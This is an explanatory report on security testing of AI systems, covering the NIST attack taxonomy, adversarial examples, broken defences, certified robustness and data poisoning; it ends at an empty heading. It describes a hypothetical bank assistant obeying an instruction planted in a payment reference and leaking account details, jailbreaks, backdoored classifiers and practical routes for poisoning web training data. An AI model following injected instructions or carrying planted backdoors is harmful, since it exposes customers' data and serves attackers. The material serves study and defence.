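# Testing AI systems against cyber-attacks, and how AI developers and the security community work together

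## What is an attack on an AI system?

An attack on an AI system is a deliberate attempt to make the system misbehave, stop working, leak information or serve the attacker. Engineers build most current AI systems with machine learning. They run a training procedure that adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs fit a large collection of examples, rather than writing out the rules themselves. This gives attackers openings that older software lacks, because anyone who can influence the examples, or find an input that the examples did not prepare the model for, can influence the result. Researchers call the study of these openings adversarial machine learning. Attackers can also still use the openings found in older software, because models run on ordinary computers.

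### A bank's assistant and its four layers

Suppose a bank puts an assistant on its website that reads customers' plain-language messages, looks up their accounts and answers. The bank took a general language model from a developer, trained it further on thousands of old customer conversations, wrote standing instructions for it (the system prompt) and connected it to the account database. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that work on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) is often divided in this way, with different organisations collecting the data, training the model, deploying it and building the application.

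The training data is at the bottom, and here it consists of the developer's collection of internet text and the bank's stored conversations. Someone who can add text to either collection can change what the model learns, an attack called data poisoning. A fraud ring might hold hundreds of innocent-looking chats with the bank, all containing the same odd phrase, hoping that the next version of the assistant will learn from them to treat the phrase as a sign of an honest customer.

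An attacker can also target the model itself, and may need only the chat window to do so. For example, a customer could jailbreak the model by wording a request so that it does something its developer trained it to refuse, such as drafting a letter that poses as the bank's fraud department.

The application around the model consists of the system prompt, the documents and records that the assistant reads, and the tools it can use. Suppose a stranger sends a customer one penny, and the payment reference contains an instruction addressed to the assistant. When the customer asks about recent payments, the assistant reads the instruction along with everything else and may follow it, for instance by revealing account details where the stranger can see them. This is an indirect prompt injection. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of this layer's weaknesses to the design of language models, which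 receive data and instructions through the same channel. They compare it to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a website passes text typed by a visitor to its database as a command.

Everything else is ordinary infrastructure, such as servers, passwords, software libraries and staff. A thief with an administrator's password can copy the account database without touching the model. AI adds some weaknesses even here. In *Software Must Be Secure by Design and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, the US cybersecurity agency CISA says that systems processing model files should guard against untrusted code, since a file presented as a model may also contain a program. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) notes that AI is only one component of a larger system, with risks ranging from data pipelines to the hardware supply chain.

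### Accidents, and attacks carried out with AI

Some of the assistant's failures are accidents, such as reading out the wrong balance because two customers share a name. The same error is an attack if a stranger caused it by planting an instruction in a payment reference. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) draws this distinction by intent, assigning unintended harm to safety and malicious actors to security. Vassilev and colleagues also exclude inaccuracy and other non-adversarial flaws from their taxonomy. Usage elsewhere is less consistent, and some researchers classify security problems as safety problems while some security writers do the reverse.

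Defining an attack by intent is clear in principle but hard to apply, because the bank's logs record the wrong balance and not the reason for it. Staff may have to investigate for some time before they know which team should handle the problem. The distinction between attacks and accidents is still worth keeping, because an accident recurs about as often as the circumstances that cause it, whereas an attacker searches for those circumstances and recreates them at will.

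Using AI to carry out an attack is different from attacking an AI system. A criminal who uses a language model to write convincing emails to the bank's customers is attacking people, and the bank's assistant may still be working normally. Much of the early policy writing was about this kind of attack. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) mainly covers how AI might help with fraud, hacking, drone attacks and propaganda, though it also includes adversarial examples (inputs altered on purpose so that a model gets them wrong) and data poisoning among the new threats. Brundage and colleagues expected AI to let attackers run sophisticated operations at a much larger scale, against victims who would not previously have been worth the effort. If so, AI developers and ordinary security teams have a reason to share what they see even when no AI system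 has been the target.

### How NIST sorts attacks

The NIST taxonomy sorts attacks by the type of system, the attacker's goal, the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's access and knowledge. People at NIST, Northeastern University, Cisco and the US and UK governments' AI institutes wrote it. One stated aim was to give a shared vocabulary to the machine-learning and cybersecurity communities, which often use different words for the same thing.

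Three of the goals come from general computer security. An attack on availability stops other people from getting timely use of the system. For example, someone might send the bank's assistant messages that take so much computation to answer that other customers have to wait. An attack on integrity makes the system work against its intended purpose and toward the attacker's, as when the assistant vouches for a fraudulent transfer. An attack on privacy extracts restricted information about customers, the training data or the model. Security specialists would normally call this "confidentiality", but Vassilev and colleagues note that machine-learning researchers have tended to use "privacy" for the secrets of both the model and the people in its data. For generative systems they add misuse, where the attacker gets around restrictions that the system's owner placed on its use. The fake letter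 from the fraud department is an example of misuse, since the assistant still works and no secret has leaked.

An AI system's life cycle has two main stages, training and deployment. Poisoning happens during training, although the damage usually appears when the system is in use. A bank that monitors only its live chat traffic will therefore see the effects of a poisoned training set but not the cause. Jailbreaks, prompt injections and most attempts to extract data happen after deployment.

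The taxonomy is most useful to a tester when it classifies attacks by what the attacker must control. For generative systems, Vassilev and colleagues list control of some training data, the ability to send queries, control of resources that the model will read while running (web pages, documents, our payment reference), and control of the model itself, for example through published model parameters or a service that lets outsiders train it further. Their longer list for predictive systems, which classify or score things, includes control over the labels on training examples and over the source code of the learning algorithm. If the bank also runs a predictive model that flags suspicious transfers, a thief who disguises a transfer needs to control only that transfer. A thief who wants to use a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, typically needs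 to control some of the training data and later put the trigger into a transfer.

Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about it, including its training data and architecture. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing and works through the normal interface. Grey-box attacks fall in between. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical; researchers study white-box attacks mainly to find out how a system holds up in the worst case. The gap between white-box and black-box attacks may be smaller than it seems. If a bank's assistant is built on a model whose parameters the developer has published, anyone can download a copy and experiment in private. Some hostile inputs that researchers found on open models also worked on closed ones.

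The table applies these categories to the attacks on the bank.

| Layer | Attack | Goal | Stage | What the attacker must control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Data poisoning through staged chats | Integrity | Training | Some of the stored conversations |
| Model | Jailbreak to obtain a fake bank letter | Misuse | Deployment | Own messages to the assistant |
| Application | Indirect prompt injection in a payment reference | Privacy | Deployment | A text that the assistant reads |
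| Infrastructure | Theft of an administrator's password | Any | Any | Outside the NIST taxonomy |

Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks that resemble traditional hacking to existing cybersecurity taxonomies, so a bank that used their categories as its only checklist would overlook the stolen password in the last row. They cite studies of real-world vulnerabilities suggesting that defenders do best to consider all the exposed parts of a system together. The categories also overlap, since indirect prompt injection appears under availability, integrity and privacy, depending on the injected instructions. The taxonomy doesn't set how much risk the bank should accept, which Vassilev and colleagues consider too dependent on the particular use.

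### Threat models

To turn such categories into a test, testers need a threat model, which describes an attacker's goal, knowledge, access and resources. One threat model for the bank might describe a customer who wants to see a neighbour's balance, knows only what the chat window shows, can send messages and small payments, and will give up after an evening. Another might describe a criminal group that has downloaded the underlying model, can pay for weeks of computing, and has bribed a contractor who prepares the training conversations. An assistant could withstand the customer but fail against the group within a day, so a claim that it is "secure" means little unless the bank specifies the attacker.

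Some researchers hoped that threat models would help advance machine-learning security as well as organise tests. At a workshop whose proceedings the US National Academies published as *Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity* (2019), the machine-learning researcher Nicolas Papernot pointed out that cryptography made progress only once its practitioners formally specified how attackers and defenders interact. He argued that machine learning might have the same opportunity because it is also largely mathematical.

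He has turned out to be right in at least one area. In membership inference, an attacker tries to work out whether a given record was in a model's training data. Researchers have defined this as a game in which the attacker queries the model and then guesses. Training methods that satisfy a mathematical definition called differential privacy provably limit the attacker's success in that game. Elsewhere the hope is far from fulfilled. Vassilev and colleagues report that widely used machine-learning algorithms have no security proofs of the strong, information-theoretic kind on which cryptography often relies. Engineers adopt many defences because they appear to work, and a new attack may defeat them.

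### Two communities and their habits

Security practitioners assume that someone will attack, so they routinely write threat models and commission penetration tests, in which an authorised team tries to break into a system to find its weaknesses. Outsiders who find a flaw customarily tell the maker privately before publishing it. Many flaws then receive a number in a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), so that everyone can refer to them the same way. *Cybersecurity Aspects of Artificial Intelligence*, an EU-hosted training text, classes penetration tests, vulnerability assessments and threat intelligence as proactive work, and distinguishes them from the reactive work of repairing damage after an incident.

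Machine-learning researchers are used to working with benchmarks and papers. A benchmark is a shared set of test problems used to compare models. Brundage and colleagues give the example of image recognition, where the best systems improved in about five years from roughly 70% correct to 98%, passing the human score of 95%. Researchers publish quickly and openly, often with their code. Vassilev and colleagues counted more than 11,000 works on adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on these models, posted to one preprint server between 2021 and July 2024. Unlike a vulnerability report, a paper may show that an attack works on a whole family of models without anyone telling a bank, for example, that it runs one of them.

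AI security and cybersecurity were never completely separate. The earliest poisoning attacks that Vassilev and colleagues record came out of cybersecurity, and targeted a system that generated signatures for computer worms in 2006 and a spam filter in 2008. People still dispute whether security practices fit AI at all. Schneier (2023), in *Security Risks of AI*, says that the starting point should be to treat AI security as a subset of cybersecurity, and he opposes making it a separate policy field. CISA takes a similar view, reasoning that AI is software, and wants AI engineers to adopt identifiers like CVE numbers. Harvard's Belfer Center, by contrast, has argued that attacks on AI exploit weaknesses inherent in the algorithms rather than bugs that a programmer can fix, and that an attacker need not hack the target or even use a computer. *Hacking AI*, from Georgetown University's Center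 for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), adds that developers often cannot patch such flaws as they would patch ordinary software.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, since one concerns procedure and the other repair. The bank can use existing procedures to log a prompt injection, give it a number, assign it to someone and warn other banks, but it may not be able to fix the underlying problem with an update. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, a later CSET report from 2023, takes a similar middle position, arguing that organisations can extend existing security processes to AI vulnerabilities and that many of the difficulties are "social, not technical".

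### The call to join them

Brundage and colleagues made the best-known early appeal for the two communities to work together. Their report grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017 and had 26 authors, from universities, OpenAI, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the security company Endgame, among others. One of its four main recommendations was to identify good practice in fields with more mature ways of handling dual-use technology, such as computer security, and apply it to AI. The first of its priority areas for research was "Learning from and with the Cybersecurity Community".

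Under that heading, the paper covers red teaming, in which people play the attacker against an organisation's own systems, along with mathematical verification, confidential reporting of AI flaws, forecasts of new attack capabilities, testing tools and secure hardware. It is firmer about red teaming than about the rest, saying that AI developers should make extensive use of it a priority, especially in critical systems. It presents the other items as questions, including whether AI needs its own procedure for reporting vulnerabilities. It also asks whether AI researchers should sometimes delay publication, as security researchers do until a developer has had the chance to fix a flaw, but warns companies not to use security as an excuse for commercial secrecy.

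On 8 April 2019 the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI presented its *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), after receiving more than 500 comments on a draft. Resilience to attack falls under one of the guidelines' seven requirements, "technical robustness and safety", under which systems should be resilient and secure, have a fallback plan, and be accurate, reliable and reproducible. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), where four of the 2018 report's authors worked, had commented on the draft. In *Advice to EU High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*, CSER compared an AI system to a bridge, which nobody would call trustworthy unless it was reliable, resilient to attack and safe for its users.

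The guidelines thus put accidents and attacks under one heading, and a developer could read the requirement as a call for better engineering in general, without considering attackers. An assessment list followed in July 2020, but it was a self-assessment, which is quite different from inviting an expert to attack the system. The EU's later AI Act separates accidents and attacks more clearly. Recital 75 (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) covers errors, faults and unexpected situations. Recital 76 (reproduced by ai-act-law.eu) covers malicious third parties who target training data, trained models or the underlying infrastructure.

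## Why do robust AI systems need testing against attackers?

Developers usually judge a model by its accuracy on examples held back from training. Suppose a bank tests a model that flags suspicious transfers on 100,000 past transfers, and it classifies 99% of them correctly. The bank can then expect about one mistake in a hundred if future transfers resemble past ones. But a thief can send transfers that don't. Once he finds a variation that gets through, he can keep sending it, and the model will be wrong every time while the bank's accuracy figure hardly changes.

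### Average and worst-case error

Write x for an input, y for the right answer and F for the model. Let the loss ℓ be 1 when the model's answer is wrong and 0 when it is right. An accuracy test estimates the expected loss:

average-case error = E[ ℓ(F(x), y) ]

Here E stands for the average over inputs from ordinary use. An attacker who can add a change δ to the input, up to some permitted size ε, is interested in the expected maximum loss:

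worst-case error = E[ max ℓ(F(x + δ), y) ], where the maximum runs over every δ of size at most ε

This is the share of inputs for which at least one permitted change produces a wrong answer. It can't be smaller than the average-case error, because leaving the input unchanged is also permitted, but it can be far larger. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, give both formulas as the targets of two training methods.

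The average is easy to estimate from a random sample, but finding the maximum requires searching all the permitted changes to every input. If the search misses the worst change, the model looks safer than it is. Weak searches cause many of the problems described below.

The threat model defines which changes to an input an attacker may make. For images, researchers usually limit either the largest change to any single pixel or the overall size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Other kinds of input lack such a convenient measure. Vassilev and colleagues note that altered text has to keep its meaning and altered network traffic has to remain valid, so methods developed on images often produce unusable text or traffic.

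### How small changes add up

Using an adversarial example against a deployed model is called evasion. Researchers demonstrated it on spam filters in 2004, and in 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to do it to neural networks. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like simple linear models. People had at first suspected that the networks were too irregular, with answers that changed erratically between training examples.

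A linear model multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds up the results, so its score is w·x. If an attacker adds a change η, the score becomes

w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η

Suppose no feature may change by more than ε. The attacker raises the score most by changing every feature by the full ε, up if its weight is positive and down if it is negative, which gives η = ε sign(w). Each feature then adds ε times the size of its weight to the score. With n features and an average weight size of m, the score rises by εmn. The effect on the score therefore grows with the number of features, even though the limit on each feature's change stays the same.

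The bank might use a linear model to check signatures on scanned cheques. Each scan has 10,000 grey pixels (100 by 100), and each pixel is a feature with a value from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The average weight size is 0.01, and the model accepts a signature if its score is above zero. A forger changes each pixel by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score, which is too little for a clerk to notice. Each change raises the score by an average of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, so all 10,000 together raise it by 1.0. A forgery that scored −0.6 now scores 0.4, so the model accepts it and the bank pays the cheque.

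Random specks of the same size would barely change the score, because about half would raise it and half would lower it. If all the weights are equally large, the typical shift is 0.0001 times the square root of 10,000, or 0.01, a hundredth of the forger's. A bank that tested its model only with random noise would conclude the model was very stable.

For a neural network, the attacker replaces the weights with the gradient, a list of numbers showing how the loss responds to a small change in each feature. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on standard sets of small images. A linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s misread 1.6% of ordinary images and 99% of altered ones. A type of neural network that misread about 1% of ordinary digits misread 89.4% of altered ones, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The changes were fairly large, up to a quarter of the brightness range,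 but people could still read the digits. A change too small to see was enough to alter how another network classified a photograph.

They also trained a network on adversarial examples with the correct labels, a method called adversarial training, and its error rate on altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size barely helped, with error rates of 86.2% for one kind of noise and 90.4% for another.

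The linear explanation is exact for linear models but disputed for deep networks. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described it as generally accepted but offered a rival account. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear explanation's main assumption, that a network is linear in the region around an input. It found that the ordinary and altered inputs lay in different linear regions, and that the network was less linear in the attacker's direction than in a random one. Vassilev and colleagues mention another possible explanation, that models rely on features that don't match human perception. The dispute matters to people designing defences, but testers can use the attack without settling it.

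Black-box attacks also work. Goodfellow and colleagues found that examples made to fool one network often fooled another, even one with a different design or different training data. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent query-based attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

These attacks also work outside the computer. Vassilev and colleagues describe an experiment in which Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on road signs and caused an image classifier to misread them. The stickers had to work from different distances and angles, and in different light, which makes such an attack harder than altering a file. They were also perfectly visible, so a test that allowed only tiny changes to each pixel would have missed them. (How often criminals bother with such methods is a separate matter, taken up with the priorities of regulators.)

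### Defences that passed their authors' tests

Researchers have proposed many defences against evasion, usually with a test that the defence passed. Other researchers have then repeatedly broken those defences with adaptive attacks, which they design or adjust using what they know about the defence.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018. The defences' developers claimed that all nine withstood white-box attacks, but none came with a mathematical proof. Seven worked by disrupting the gradient an attacker would follow. Some inserted a step that has no usable gradient, some added randomness that changed the gradient at every attempt, and others passed the input through so many computations that the gradient shrank to nothing or exploded. The models still had adversarial examples, but the standard search could no longer find them.

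Athalye and colleagues got around these obstacles with fairly simple methods. When a step had no gradient, they ran the input through the real defence but used a smooth approximation of that step to calculate the gradient. For defences that relied on randomness, they averaged over many attempts. They broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly, while staying within the limits on the attacker given in each defence's original paper. Accuracy under attack fell to between 0% and 9% for the six defences when each was used on its own.

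Their paper also lists five warning signs of a spoiled gradient. One is that random guessing finds adversarial examples where the gradient search finds none. Another is that an attacker who may change the input without limit still sometimes fails. Researchers began to treat the list as a test that a defence could pass, although Athalye and colleagues had warned that the signs might not cover every case. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) confirmed that they don't in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*.

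Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that almost no defences were tested against adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third were in 2018, and nearly all were by 2020. To see whether better testing had produced better defences, they attacked thirteen recent defences from the leading conferences and got past all of them. Most gave no added protection, because accuracy under attack fell to that of an undefended or baseline model.

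Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to do this. Many of the researchers who built the defences had tested them with an adaptive attack that broke an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own. Others had set the search to maximise a quantity that didn't reliably indicate a successful attack, so even a perfect search could have failed. Before publishing, Tramèr and colleagues contacted the researchers behind every defence. All agreed that the attacks worked, except in one case where nobody replied. It seems that competent people had tested their own work in good faith and still missed the weakness.

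Much the same has now happened with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The team included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. For most of the defences, the attack success rate originally reported was close to zero, meaning almost no attempts reached the attacker's goal. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

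The twelve defences covered four approaches. Some added protective wording to the model's instructions, and the attack success rate against two of these rose from as low as 1% on a fixed set of attacks to above 95%. Others trained the model on known attacks, and the rate against one of these rose from 2% to 96%. A third group put a separate filter before or after the model, and even the most resistant filter let through 71% of attacks. The last group relied on a check that was meant to be secret from the attacker. One of these failed 76% of the time against an attacker who didn't know about the check and 95% of the time against one who did.

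Nasr and colleagues blame the way developers test. Many reuse a published list of attack prompts, some of which developers have already trained their models to resist. Others run an automatic attack with little computing power and don't adapt it to the defence. Programs that needed little computing power had proved better than people at finding adversarial examples for images, but people were still better at attacking language models in 2025. In a competition with more than 500 participants, people succeeded in every scenario. An automatic search succeeded in 69% of the subset of scenarios where the team compared the two directly.

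These three studies support the conclusion that a defence's success against attacks chosen in advance is a poor guide to how well it will work once attackers adapt to it. They don't measure how often defences fail in general, because none of them drew a random sample and the attackers were an overlapping group of unusually skilled people, with Carlini an author of all three. Nasr and colleagues also chose the attack most likely to work against each defence and deliberately didn't limit the computing power, so a casual attacker would do worse. They accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attacks.

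Adversarial training held up better against the attacks by Athalye and colleagues. One model trained this way kept 47% accuracy on small photographs, and they found nothing that invalidated the claims made about it. The method works only if training includes a strong search for the most damaging change to an input, repeated as the model improves. A model trained against one kind of change may have little resistance to another. Adversarial training also takes a lot of computation and usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, so a developer who chose between two models by that accuracy alone might pick the one that is easier to attack.

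### Guarantees instead of tests

The alternative to testing is certified robustness, a mathematical proof that no permitted change to an input can alter the model's answer. Each certificate applies to one input and has a radius, the size up to which no change alters the answer. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and whose certificates have at least a chosen radius.

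Randomized smoothing is the most widely used method for large models. The defender makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, asks the model to classify them all and returns the most common answer. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ, the most common answer has probability p₁, and the runner-up has probability p₂. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the answer can't change within the radius

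R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, Φ⁻¹ gives about 1.28 and −1.28. With noise of 0.5, R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The proof works by finding the worst possible model. When an attacker shifts the image, the cloud of noisy copies shifts with it, and the old and new clouds still largely overlap. Cohen and colleagues showed that, among all models that assign the original cloud to the right class with probability p₁, the shift does the most damage to a linear one whose boundary lies at right angles to the shift. With two classes, that model's probability of the right answer after a shift of length d is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − d/σ). In our example this falls to one half when d reaches 0.64, and until then the right answer wins the vote. No other model with the same p₁ can do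 worse, so the guarantee holds for any network.

A radius of 0.64 is small. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, the guarantee covers a change to one value of about 163 of the 255 brightness steps, or to a thousand values of about five steps each. Nobody would see the difference if every value in a 224 by 224 colour image changed by a single step. But that change has a length of about 1.5, which is outside the guarantee, as are most changes made with stickers. Researchers have extended smoothing to some other measures of size and to geometric changes such as rotation, but each extension covers only the changes it specifies.

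The certificate also guarantees only that the answer will stay the same, and that answer may be wrong. The proof applies equally to a model that someone poisoned during training. Because the probabilities are estimated from samples, there is a small chance, set by the defender, that a certificate is invalid. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) puts the usual number of samples at tens or hundreds of thousands per input, and notes that the technique was designed for classification. A bank could use it to classify scanned signatures, but an assistant that writes free text has no short list of classes to vote on.

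*Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, a 2021 survey, cites a "Shadow Attack" by Ghiasi and colleagues that breaks even certified defences. A valid proof of robustness holds whenever its conditions are met, so such an attack has to violate those conditions, for instance by making a change to the image that is larger than the proof covers but still looks natural.

The main alternative to smoothing is to build networks whose output provably can't change faster than a known rate K, the Lipschitz constant. If an input's score is s away from the point where the answer flips, no change shorter than s/K can flip it. In the signature model, if all 10,000 weights have size 0.01, K is exactly 1, so no change shorter than 0.6 could flip the answer for the forgery that scored −0.6. The forger's change had a length of 1.0, so the guarantee didn't cover it. Such certificates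 are exact and need no sampling, but for deep networks the calculated K is often far too high, which makes the certified radius tiny.

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) report progress on this problem with a network in which K stays both known and tight. They scaled it to two billion parameters, while earlier networks of this kind used on large collections of photographs mostly had fewer than about a hundred million. The table compares their results with those of Cohen and colleagues on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand categories.

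| Method | Radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing (Cohen and colleagues) | 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| Smoothing (Cohen and colleagues) | 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| Smoothing (Cohen and colleagues) | 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| Smoothing (Cohen and colleagues) | 3.0 | 12% | 44% |
| Exact certificate (Hu and colleagues) | 0.14 | 41.2% | 57.0% |
| Exact certificate (Hu and colleagues) | 1.0 | 22.4% | 41.0% |

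At a radius of 1.0, the 2026 exact method certifies fewer images than smoothing did in 2019, though the best earlier exact method in the 2026 paper's comparison certified only 14.2%. On CIFAR-10, a much easier image collection with ten categories, the paper's largest model correctly classified 92.7% of unaltered images and reached 81.7% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.14.

Smoothing has improved as well. The amount of noise has long been a trade-off, since a little gives good accuracy at small radii but large radii need a lot. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, use a second smoothed model to choose the noise for each image. On ImageNet they report gains over earlier work of 8.6% at a radius of 0.5 and 17.1% at 1.0. On CIFAR-10 the method needs about 60% more computation for each answer. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026)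 replaces much of the sampling with calculation and makes certification nearly ten times faster. These advances concern small changes to images, and even there the model loses a good deal of ordinary accuracy.

### Can testing ever prove that a system is secure?

Testing can't prove that an AI system is secure, except in the rare case where testers can check every permitted input. Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs to find only one way past a defence, while the defender has to show that there is none. Nasr and colleagues say that a test can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken". A sceptic might conclude that the money for attack testing would be better spent on proofs, or on keeping the system away from anything valuable.

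But a test can prove that a claim of security is false, and the record above suggests that many such claims are. A bank that bought one of the twelve language-model defences because of its near-zero attack success rate would have connected its assistant to customers' accounts on a false assumption. A single successful attack during testing would have revealed the error. The bank could not have relied on a proof instead, because nobody had a certificate for those systems.

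Testing also shows developers which defences are worth their effort. Adversarial training stood out in 2018 because it withstood attacks that broke competing defences. Tramèr and colleagues found that adding any of several other defences to adversarial training made models easier to attack than using adversarial training alone, so developers would be safer leaving those defences out. These results are useful even though the surviving defence might fail later. How much confidence in a defence a failed attack justifies depends on how hard the testers tried and on the statistics of their results, which the section on test methods covers.

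Where a certificate exists, certified accuracy is a lower bound on the model's true worst-case accuracy, apart from a small sampling error, and accuracy under the best known attack is an upper bound. Suppose a smoothed model has a certified accuracy of 37%, and an attack limited to the same radius reduces its accuracy to 45%. Its true worst-case accuracy lies between those figures, and a better proof or a better attack would narrow the range. A bank's chat assistant generally has no certified lower bound above zero, so the bank has only the upper bound, which a new attack may reduce.

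## How can training data and model components be corrupted?

The attacks described so far target models that have not been tampered with. An attacker can also corrupt the model itself by altering its training data or model file before the model is used.

Data poisoning has three stages. First, the attacker adds material to a dataset that a developer will train on. The developer then trains the model, which learns from the planted examples along with the rest. Finally, the effect appears when people use the model, either on all inputs or only on those that contain a trigger.

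The fraud ring's staged chats plant a backdoor, with their odd phrase as the trigger. Ordinary customers never type that phrase, so they see nothing unusual, and nothing else in the training data contradicts what the staged chats teach. If the ring instead filled the stored conversations with false information about fees, the next version of the assistant would give many customers wrong answers, and someone at the bank would probably notice.

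### Backdoors in image classifiers

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) was an early demonstration of an attack using corrupted training data. In its scenario, a customer pays an outside firm to train a neural network and accepts the result only if it does well on test images the firm has never seen. The dishonest firm copies some training images, adds a small mark to each copy, mislabels the copies and trains the network on both the originals and the copies.

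In their first experiment, Gu and colleagues marked images of handwritten digits with one bright pixel in the corner. They tested all 90 ways of making a network mistake one digit for another. The backdoored networks' error rate on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network without a backdoor, but they gave the attacker's chosen answer for more than 99.9% of marked digits.

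Gu and colleagues then trained three detectors for US traffic signs, each with a different mark about the size of a Post-it note: a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. The networks classified between 90% and 94% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. On clean signs their average accuracy was between 87.1% and 90.2%, against 90.0% for a normally trained network, so they would have passed the customer's acceptance test. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The BadNets attacker can choose almost any mark because he trains the model to respond to it, whereas Eykholt and colleagues had to work out which sticker patterns would fool a normally trained model.

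Retraining weakened the backdoor without removing it. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network trained on US signs and retrained its final layers on clean Swedish signs. The retrained network scored 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs bearing the backdoor's trigger, compared with 72.7% and 70.2% for a network without the backdoor. If the attacker amplified the neurons that responded to the trigger, and the network was then retrained, accuracy on signs with the trigger could drop to 45.1%, though accuracy on clean signs also fell, to 68.3%.

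### Getting material into web data

The BadNets attacker ran the whole training process, but most attackers would have to get their material into the data from outside. Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. Some of the domain names on the lists have expired, so anyone can buy them and serve different pictures. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated that an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which each contain hundreds of millions, for $60 a year at 2023 prices.

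Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests for images without serving any. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. In a private simulation, they replaced 1,000 images in LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the total, and 60% of their attempts made a model misclassify a picture they had chosen.

A second attack exploited the timing of Wikipedia's snapshots. Editors often undo vandalism within minutes, but dataset builders use the site's twice-monthly snapshots, which copy articles in a predictable order. A malicious edit made just before an article is copied stays in the snapshot even if editors later undo it. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles this way, leaving aside obstacles such as account bans.

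Carlini and colleagues notified the maintainers of all ten datasets. Six of the datasets now come with SHA-256 hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if a file changes, and Carlini and colleagues added a hash check to the most popular download tool. Three large collections published after the paper first appeared still had no hashes. The check can also discard a lot of usable data. Of 3.3 million images in a 2018 collection, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. A user who enforced the hashes would discard the other 1.8 million, most of which had probably changed for innocent reasons such as resizing.

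In 2023 Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had used the expired-domain attack. Since then, opponents of AI have begun feeding junk to web crawlers, and *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) traces where it ends up. One tool, Nepenthes, traps crawlers in a maze of generated pages. FineWeb is a public training corpus built from web crawls up to June 2025, and a search of two of its monthly crawls, which hold more than 443 million documents, found one Nepenthes page. Another project, Poison Fountain, supplies code, and an audit found defects in 66.5% of the code documents. The quality filters used for StarCoder2, a code-writing model, let 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code through. A single maze page is very unlikely to change a model, but these cases show that hostile material can pass through real crawlers and standard filters.

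How much a determined attacker could get through is a matter of multiplying probabilities. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, considered someone who posts comments automatically across the web. Among 181,857 crawled pages, 3.4% had comments. The software that extracts text from pages kept 71.9% of simulated planted comments, and 5.5% of those survived the filters of one openly documented training pipeline:

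0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

About one attempt in 750 would therefore succeed, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the final corpus would have to try nearly 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. But they posted nothing on live sites, so the estimate doesn't fully account for spam protection, and AI companies may crawl and filter differently. The researchers also ruled out advertisements, because the extracted text doesn't include them.

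### The 250-document study

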